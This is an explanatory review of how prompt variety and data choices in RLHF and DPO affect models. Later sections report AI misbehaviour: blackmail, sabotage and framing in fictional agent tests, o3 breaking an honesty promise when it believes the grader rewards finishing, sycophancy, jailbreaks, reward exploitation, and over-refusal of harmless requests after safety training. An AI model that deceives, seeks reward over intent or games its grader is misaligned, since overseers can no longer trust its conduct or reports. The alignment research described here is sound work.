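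They also used word pairs to choose new data. Starting from 6,000 prompts, they added 6,000 more from HH-RLHF, choosing each for its low overlap with two random existing prompts. The control was a random set of 12,000 prompts. The selection raised the share of distinct word pairs only from about 17.2% to 18.0%. In six comparisons, the average reward changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points, with a mean of +0.25, so the benefit was small at best. All the added prompts came from the original dataset, so the test doesn't show how well the selection would work on generated prompts.

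### New prompts or new pairs

Experiments with DPO seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) collected responses to each prompt from four models and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and a random lower-rated response as the rejected one, so each prompt supplied one pair.

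Several benchmark scores rose noticeably as the number of unique prompts increased. The final datasets had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. Lambert and colleagues also tried enlarging a dataset without adding prompts. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and four responses can form six pairs. By using more of the possible pairs, they expanded the data from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000. On average, the largest set worked about as well as the smallest, but scores on school mathematics, reading comprehension and AlpacaEval fell slightly.

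The two studies can be reconciled because Song and colleagues added new responses, while the extra UltraFeedback pairs only recombined existing ones. If annotators rank four responses A, B, C and D, from best to worst, the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D already imply the other three. Three of the six pairs (B–C, B–D and C–D) also train the policy to favour a response that isn't the best. PRO offsets this by also training the policy to imitate the best response, which standard DPO does not do.

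The budgets also differed, because Lambert and colleagues didn't hold the amount of labelling fixed in their test of unique prompts: every new prompt came with newly rated responses. Their model had already been through extensive supervised fine-tuning, whereas Song and colleagues started from base models, which first have to learn what a helpful answer looks like. A few thousand prompts may be enough for that. Song and colleagues also tested on prompts from the dataset they had trained on, while Lambert and colleagues tested mathematics, coding, knowledge and safety, where a wider range of prompts is more likely to matter.

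A fairer test would run DPO twice with the same model, benchmarks and number of updates, using 48,000 rated responses to 24,000 prompts in one run and 48,000 rated responses to 12,000 prompts in the other.

Better responses to old prompts can help DPO. Lambert and colleagues took the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets, generated new responses and labels, and got better results than with the original ones. Including responses from the policy also helped, perhaps because the pairs then showed the kind of mistakes the policy makes.

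### Which new prompts helped

Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen in supervised fine-tuning with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, though not consistently. When they added unused prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to their best 8B mixture, the average score fell from 62.27 to 61.55. The drop may be noise, since the best mixture appears to be listed twice, with averages of 62.27 and 61.25. The final 70B dataset did include the unused WildChat prompts.

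They also used personas to generate prompts for instruction following, mathematics and coding. The instruction-following prompts raised both the average score and the score on IFEval, a test of checkable constraints such as word limits. The mathematics and coding prompts did not improve scores in those skills and slightly lowered the average.

How the instruction-following pairs were labeled may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and the answer to the easier version became the rejected response to the original. Suppose the original asks for a 50-word summary of an email, including a list of deadlines. The easier version drops the word limit, so a 120-word answer to it is clearly wrong for the original. The pair has a reliable label and shows the policy exactly which instruction the rejected answer broke. A judge's preference between two long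 mathematical solutions may be much less reliable.

Another set attached constraints to ordinary instructions and relied on GPT-4o's ratings to choose the preferred response. Lambert and colleagues used a program to check the preferred responses in 66,000 of these pairs, and only about 26,000 met their constraints. In the other 60% or so, either GPT-4o had overlooked a broken constraint or none of the four responses had met them all. Training on the 26,000 pairs that passed raised the IFEval score by only 1 point and slightly lowered the average. The program didn't check the rejected responses, so many of them may have met the constraints too, and a model learns nothing about following constraints from a pair in which both responses do.

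Mislabelled pairs are common in other public datasets too. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five DPO datasets, including the one from Tülu 3. They used a language model to rate the quality and difficulty of each prompt and a reward model to score both responses. In four of the datasets, the reward model's scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. Some of the mismatches may have been the reward model's errors, but removing the mismatched pairs seems to have helped.

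Their own dataset, UltraMix, draws on all five. The first version kept clear prompts and pairs whose labels the reward model confirmed, and discarded duplicates and most pairs with a low-scoring preferred response. Two later versions added data. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
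| Tülu 3 | 271,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With more questions and reasoning tasks | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset and gave better results on all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues tried. Scores rose each time they added data, so the dataset's small size doesn't explain the improvement. Even the last 3,000 pairs helped, although their prompts were only of average quality. They chose the additions after seeing weak results on mathematics, coding and instruction following, so they partly fitted the dataset to the benchmarks. Their filters also acted on prompts and labels together, and no single filter worked as well alone. The experiment therefore supports careful selection, but it can't show how many prompts a developer needs.

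### Why reward models gain more than policies

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, studied the reward model and the policy separately, mostly using GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model. They trained the reward model on up to 11,000 mathematics problems with solutions labelled right or wrong. In one series of runs, they used all the problems and varied the number of solutions per problem from 5 to 40. In the other, they used 40 solutions per problem and varied the number of problems.

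Hou and colleagues found that, for the same total number of solutions, training a reward model on more problems always worked better. For example, five solutions to each of 11,000 problems and 40 solutions to each of 1,375 both make 55,000 training examples, but the first set produces a better reward model. They judged each model by how often it picked a correct solution from 4 or 64 candidates, and the advantage of more problems was larger with 64.

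The policy gained less from additional prompts. During PPO training on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, while scores in mathematics and coding rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The next table shows the effect of sampling more responses to each prompt on the policy's average score across five benchmarks, which was 50.7% before PPO.

| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
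|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| 32B | 53.5% | 53.6% |

Using 16 responses per prompt instead of four requires about four times as much sampling and improves results by less than a point. On AlignBench, a test of general chat, however, 16 responses made the results clearly worse. Hou and colleagues recommend four to eight responses per prompt, a moderate number of good prompts for the policy, and as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model.

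The difference makes sense if the reward model is the bottleneck. A new problem exposes the reward model to new kinds of mistakes, but the policy can learn from a new prompt only what the reward model can recognise. Hou and colleagues suggest inaccurate rewards as a possible cause, and another of their results fits this explanation. With the same 32B reward model, a 9B policy gained 4.4 points on average and a 200B policy only 1.9, perhaps because the reward model misses a stronger policy's subtler mistakes.

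But the evidence on policy prompts comes from tracking scores during training. Distinguishing the effect of more prompts from that of longer training would require separate runs with small and large prompt sets. Also, the reward-model experiment used mathematics with known answers, where labels are more reliable than human preferences.

### When five million prompts add nothing

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) give more direct evidence that the reward can be the limit in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added five million training prompts, mainly in mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing, to their original million. Their 25B model's overall score was 37.7 both with and without the additional prompts.

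Shen and colleagues' reward model compares the policy's response with a reference answer and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For mathematics and similar tasks, the reference is a known answer, and for other tasks it is the best of several responses from an earlier model. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts. But when Shen and colleagues read the responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that inflated the score, and that this problem was worst where the scores were highest.

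Pre-PPO keeps only the new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects, because these prompts are harder for the policy and offer less opportunity to exploit the reward model. Adding the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts to the original million raised a 150B model's score on a difficult test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Starting the training with coding and mathematics, where the rewards are harder to exploit, raised it to 35.4. Human evaluators also preferred the combined method, scoring it 67.6, compared with 64.4 for training on the original prompts alone.

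Keeping the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts gave noticeably better results than keeping the lowest 20% or 50%. Part of the benefit may come from adding fewer prompts rather than the right ones, so a random 10% would have been a useful control. Low scores can also indicate faulty prompts that no response could satisfy. Selecting low-scoring prompts makes most sense when a developer has reason to distrust high scores. It differs from eva's approach, which selects prompts with a large gap between the best and worst rewards.

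### Dividing a computing budget

In reinforcement learning, nobody has to label the responses, so the budget is mostly computing time. A standard formula from survey statistics gives one way to divide it. Suppose that adding a prompt costs $c_p$ and sampling a response costs $c_r$. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation of the average reward between prompts, and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between responses to the same prompt. The number of responses per prompt that gives the most accurate estimate of the overall average reward is

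$$K = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}}$$

If a prompt costs four times as much as a response and the two standard deviations are equal, the best number of responses per prompt is two. If responses to the same prompt vary twice as much as prompts do, it is four. When prompts are almost free, the formula gives one response per prompt, but GRPO needs at least two because it compares responses to the same prompt. The formula is also for measuring a policy's reward, and learning from the responses may require more of them.

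A more specific analysis, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), also finds that adding prompts is better when every response takes the same amount of compute. In practice, the first response to a prompt takes more compute than the rest, because the computer processes the prompt once and then reuses the result. According to this theory, the best number of responses per prompt grows with the 2/3 power of the ratio between the compute needed to process a prompt and the compute needed to generate a response, so a ratio eight times as large makes the best number four times as large. Long prompts with short answers, such as a request to summarise a 50-page report in a sentence, therefore justify more responses.

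Experiments in *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) show that the best number of responses per problem rises with the computing budget and then levels off. On fixed hardware, a developer who can run only a few updates should favour more problems per update, while one who can run many should favour more responses per problem. The point where the benefit levels off depends on the model, the dataset size and the problem difficulty, so the recommendation of four to eight responses is not a general rule. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) proposes varying the number of responses between prompts and between passes over the data, with more for prompts the model can still learn more from.

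### Training on a single problem

The extreme choice is to use one prompt and sample responses to it repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with GRPO and verifiable rewards. Training on one mathematics problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems also raised it to 73.6%. The average over six benchmarks was 35.7% after training on one problem and 35.9% after training on 1,209.

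One of the best training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model could already do nearly all of this problem before training. 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, made up 58% of its answers, and 12.8, the slightly wrong answer recorded in the dataset, made up 6%. Each training step used 1,024 responses to this problem, divided among eight updates. The model learned to give the recorded answer within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. After about 1.4 million responses, its reasoning on the sail problem became a mix of correct steps and multilingual gibberish, but its answers to other problems remained readable and accurate.

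Most of the problems that Wang and colleagues tried raised the MATH500 score by about 28 to 38 points. The exceptions were smaller gains of 18 points from a problem with a wrong recorded answer and 9 points from one so hard that the model got almost no rewards.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues changed the recorded answer to the sail problem. They also tried removing the reward and training the model only to vary its output. The table shows the best MATH500 score from each run.

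| Training signal | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Recorded answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Correct answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, 4 | 57.0% |
| Wrong answer that the model never gives | 64.4% |
| No reward, varied output only | 63.4% |

The model gained 27 points without any information about which answers were right, so it can't have learned that much mathematics from the sail problem. Better formatting explains part of the gain. The untrained model sometimes repeats itself and never states a final answer, and almost any training can correct this. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from some single problems to better formatting, and a similarly large part of the improvement from the full set. Some problems, including the sail problem, brought gains beyond that. They conclude that the base model already had the reasoning ability.

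Results with other models support this interpretation. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one problem raised its average score from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training it on 1,209 problems raised it to 19.8%. The two results are close because neither kind of training improved the model much. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 6.9 points from one problem and 10.5 from 16, and the full set had a clearer advantage. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested logic puzzles as well as mathematics and found that a single example worked only when the model was already well suited to the task.

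Some of the existing ability may be memory of the test questions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that one-example training and training with random or incorrect rewards produce large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but smaller ones for OLMo2 and Llama 3. It suggests that Qwen's original training data overlapped more with the benchmarks. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a group of components that retrieves memorised solutions in Qwen2.5 models trained with meaningless rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's output is. These last two studies concern uninformative rewards, so they help explain the gain without any reward more than the further gain from a correct answer.

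The one-example result therefore shows that a few prompts can be enough when training only has to bring out an ability the model already has, not that prompts matter little in general. A model that can't yet explain a laboratory result to a patient would probably need prompts that show it how. The result is also hard to transfer to preference training. A program can check the answer to the sail problem, however many responses the policy writes. But a million summaries of one email would give the policy a million chances to find the reward model's mistakes about that email.

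## Does varied training carry good behaviour, or reward-seeking, to new situations?

A policy summarising an email for a manager can earn a high reward by working out what the manager needs to know, or by working out what the reward model tends to score highly. Both approaches lead to the same summary if the reward model is accurate, but they lead to different ones when the reward model makes a mistake, as it may on unfamiliar prompts, or when the policy concludes that nothing is scoring it. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

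Varied prompts may encourage the intended behaviour. A habit that works with only one template or one kind of request stops earning reward when the prompts vary, so training favours behaviour that works everywhere, as doing what the user wants should. But pursuing reward also works across emails, laboratory results and computer code. Varied prompts can't remove reward-seeking in the same way, and might even help it displace narrower habits. Both arguments could be right, because a model could lose its prompt-specific habits and become more reward-seeking in the same training run.

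### Answering a misleading prompt like a plain one

Some text in a prompt changes the model's answer when it should not. A model may agree with a wrong answer because the user favours it, which is a form of sycophancy. It may also give dangerous instructions because the request is part of a role-play, which is a common kind of jailbreak. Unlike neutral rewording, this kind of text pushes the model towards a specific bad response.

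Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore such text. Their main method has four steps:

1. Choose a plain prompt that the model already handles well.
2. Record the model's own response to it.
3. Add misleading text to the prompt, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
4. Use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to give the recorded response to the longer prompt.

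Nobody has to write the right answer, because the model supplies it. A variant leaves out the responses and trains the model's internal activations instead. If $x$ is the plain prompt, $x'$ is the misleading one and $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, the loss is the average of

$$\big\|h^{\text{new}}_{t,l}(x') - h^{\text{old}}_{t,l}(x)\big\|^2$$

over all layers and over the tokens that end both prompts. "Old" refers to the model before this training.

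Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, which makes this a direct test of prompt augmentation in preference training. Each pair of responses is attached to the misleading prompt. The preferred response is the one the model gave to the plain prompt, and the rejected response is the one it gave to the misleading prompt, so labelling the pairs requires no annotator or reward model.

In the sycophancy test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each model avoided choosing it.

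| Model | No extra training | Supervised | Activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion changed by at most 2.5 points in each of these runs. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic, possibly because Gemini usually resisted the suggestion already. Both responses in many of its pairs would then choose the same option, and training would reward some accidental difference between them.

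For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused when they were plain and answered when they were disguised. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They tested on two sets of disguised harmful requests, which included kinds of jailbreak absent from training, and on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

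| Training | ClearHarm attacks that worked | WildGuardTest attacks that worked | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Supervised | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

The supervised method and DPO stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but they also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. A model that had only learned to ignore the disguise would have kept answering those. Every recorded response in the jailbreak training was a refusal, though, so a model could do equally well by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how they chose the final version of each model, since other settings gave smaller safety gains but fewer refusals.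 They expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would also help.

Similarly, the user in the sycophancy training always favoured a wrong answer, so a model could do well by avoiding whatever the user suggested. A test in which the user suggests the right answer would show whether the model ignores suggestions or just contradicts them.

The method also relies on developers to judge which text is irrelevant. "I think the deadline is Friday" should not change the deadline in a summary, but "my manager has never heard of this project" should change how much the summary explains. If the model responds badly to the plain prompt, consistency training will spread the bad response to more prompts.

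### Training situations unlike the test

Consistency training starts from a weakness the developer already knows about. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied whether good behaviour transfers to situations nothing like the training prompts. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios where the model works on its own with tools such as email, and could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

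Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Its good behaviour also seemed to depend partly on the AI's name in the prompt, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI wasn't called Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on scenarios much like the test, with the assistant behaving well in every example. They then tried a version in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning. To get these responses, they added instructions about values to the prompt, then removed the instructions before training. A very different dataset consisted of ordinary chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

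| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite of responses | 3 million | 19% |

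The advice data matched the best result with a small fraction of the tokens, although its prompts were far less like the test. The last row shows that the new prompts were not enough by themselves. Most of the benefit disappeared when Kutasov and colleagues skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Skipping the step that revised the prompts raised the rate only to 2%.

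Training on scenarios like the test also made progress look greater than it was. It reduced misbehaviour in those scenarios but not on a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test but misbehaved more than later models in situations far from its training data.

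One reinforcement learning experiment did isolate a change in the prompts. Kutasov and colleagues took chat prompts containing harmful requests or jailbreaks and, without changing the user's messages, added definitions of tools the task never required and longer, more varied system prompts (the instructions that come before a user's message). Some of these system prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. Mixing these prompts with the simple ones made behaviour improve faster in the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, a "small but significant" effect.

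This is some of the best evidence for the first argument, because the model had to act with tools in the test but never in training. But the experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it can't show which one helped. It also can't show why the model behaved better. The model might have learned that it should not harm people, or that graders penalise harm even when tools are present. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting rewards when its training encourages this.

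In a broader version of the same idea, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in fields that include health, law and engineering. It found evidence that the good behaviour extended beyond the trained situations. This supports adding prompts about good behaviour, but testing whether variety helps would require comparing prompts from many fields with the same number from one field.

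### Good behaviour on only some prompts

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models whose behaviour on training prompts reveals almost nothing about their behaviour elsewhere. They start by describing a policy as a mixture of $N$ simpler ones:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training prompts, the mixture earns $\sum_i w_i r_i$. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if training changes only the weights, the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest $r_i$ shrinks towards zero. If several policies tie for the highest, those with larger starting weights increase their lead. The policies' behaviour on other prompts has no effect on how the weights change.

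To test this in a language model, the researchers gave Gemma 3 1B two personas. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B". "Bob" did the opposite. The questions were the same under both labels. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 examples, the model responded as each persona about half the time.

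Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. The original Gemma model scored 65%, so the training had mainly selected a persona that was willing to answer the questions under label A, rather than teaching the model how to answer them. The same pattern appeared in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when the two kinds of prompt were reading-comprehension and science questions instead of the same questions with different labels.

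More varied training does not always solve the problem. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used six different prompt labels and built a model that, after training on any three, would refuse questions with the other three. They also built a model that responded to the year in a prompt. After training on 2025 prompts, it still performed poorly on 2026 and 2027 prompts, and further training on 2026 prompts did not fix its performance on 2027 ones.

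These models failed because their designers gave them personas that would fail, and ordinary models may not divide so neatly into personas. But the formula also shows that variety helps if the mixture includes a third persona, Carol, who answers correctly under both labels. With training on label A alone, Alice and Carol both get a reward of 1, so Alice ends up with the most weight if she starts with more than Carol. With equal numbers of A and B prompts, Carol still gets 1 while Alice and Bob each average 0.5, so Carol ends up with the most weight.

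Suppose the mixture also includes a reward-seeking persona, Dave, who answers correctly because he believes that correct answers earn reward. He earns the same reward as Carol however many kinds of question the developer adds, and their starting weights determine which of them gains weight relative to the other. If the reward is sometimes wrong and Dave can tell when, he earns more than Carol and eventually takes over. This could take a long time if he starts with little weight. In a mixture of just these two, he would need about eight times as much training to reach 50% of the weight if he started at 1% as he would if he started at 10%.

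### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

Variety might even strengthen reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be anything that a model's responses display to varying degrees, such as caution or reasoning about the grader. An environment is a kind of task together with the way its responses earn reward. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one such strategy.

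A calculation much simpler than the framework shows where such a prediction can come from. Suppose training divides its updates equally among $K$ kinds of task. On each kind, the policy can earn full reward with a local strategy that works only there, which it initially uses with probability $p_{\text{local}}$. It can also earn full reward with a general strategy that works on every kind, with initial probability $p_{\text{general}}$. All its other responses earn nothing. While both strategies are still rare, the logarithms of their probabilities grow at rates proportional to

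$$\frac{p_{\text{local}}}{K} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{general}}$$

Only one update in $K$ reinforces any particular local strategy, but every update can reinforce the general one. The general strategy therefore takes over first if

$$K > \frac{p_{\text{local}}}{p_{\text{general}}}$$

If each local strategy starts at 5% and reward-seeking starts at 0.1%, the threshold is 50 kinds of task, so the local strategies win with 10 kinds and reward-seeking wins with 100. If reward-seeking starts at 0.05% instead, the threshold doubles to 100.

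*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model. Enough variety makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. When the starting probability and the variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where this reasoning becomes dominant from those where it doesn't, as in the calculation above.

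These are derivations, and they depend on what counts as a general strategy. The inequality doesn't refer to reward, so reading the request carefully, or trying to give the user what they need, would gain the same advantage from variety if it worked on every kind of task. The calculation explains why variety favours general strategies over local ones, and the first argument uses the same reasoning to explain why variety promotes good behaviour. But the calculation can't show which general strategy wins, because that depends on how common each one is at the start, how well it transfers in practice, and how often the reward favours something the developer didn't want.

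How well reward-seeking transfers is also uncertain. A model that has learned which summaries a reward model scores highly may be little better at guessing what a hidden coding test checks. Apollo Research and its collaborators tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Evidence that the framework describes how traits spread makes the prediction more credible, but a direct test would have to vary the number of environments and measure reward-seeking afterwards.

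### Reward-seeking during an o3 training run

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that pursues reward and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the same model on different invented documents. In one experiment, one copy's documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other copy's documents say the reverse. If the copies' behaviour then differs in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the difference measures reward-seeking.

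If the prompt stated the grader's preference instead, a model might not believe it, or might recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues found examples of this, including one in which a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

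| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was often honest when it believed honesty earned reward, so an ordinary honesty test with a grader that rewarded honesty could have made it look trustworthy.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers during training. The results changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users and developers and did not mention a grader, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to the documents in general. In a separate experiment, training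 another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit its reward increased the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

All the o3 versions came from one training run, and the experiment did not vary prompt diversity. The rise could reflect more training, flaws in the rewards or a change in the kinds of task over time. Højmark and colleagues argue that adding more kinds of prompt may not remove reward-seeking, for the same reason that Dave can't be separated from Carol, but did not test this.

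The rise may not be typical of reinforcement learning either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no such rise when the same method was tried on versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 differs in many ways from the model that showed the rise, including in its training, so this single attempt can't show why the results differed.

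### An experiment that would separate the arguments

The missing experiment would train several copies of one model with the same number of prompts, responses and updates. Each copy's prompts would come from 5, 50 or 500 kinds of task. For half the copies, the reward would always match the developer's intention. For the rest, it would be wrong in a known way on a small share of prompts, for example by favouring confident summaries that leave out a deadline.

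Each copy would then need two tests. The first would measure good behaviour on kinds of task that no copy had been trained on. A reward-seeking model that believes a grader is watching would also pass this test, so the second would use Højmark and colleagues' invented documents to measure how far the copy's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader.

If variety mainly removes prompt-specific habits, going from 5 kinds of task to 500 should improve behaviour on new tasks without increasing sensitivity to the grader. If variety favours reward-seeking, that sensitivity should rise, probably more so when the reward contains errors. Behaviour on new tasks could also improve while sensitivity to the grader rises. A developer would then see better results on ordinary tests even though the model was becoming less trustworthy without a grader.

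The comparison would need a few controls. The documents should sometimes set users against developers, to check that variety doesn't make a model more responsive to every new belief. The copy trained on 500 kinds of task would get little practice on each and might earn less reward, so it should be compared with the others both after equal training and at equal reward. For preference training, the reward should come from a reward model trained on labels from a larger, more accurate reward model. The larger model's scores would show which of the policy's high rewards were deserved.
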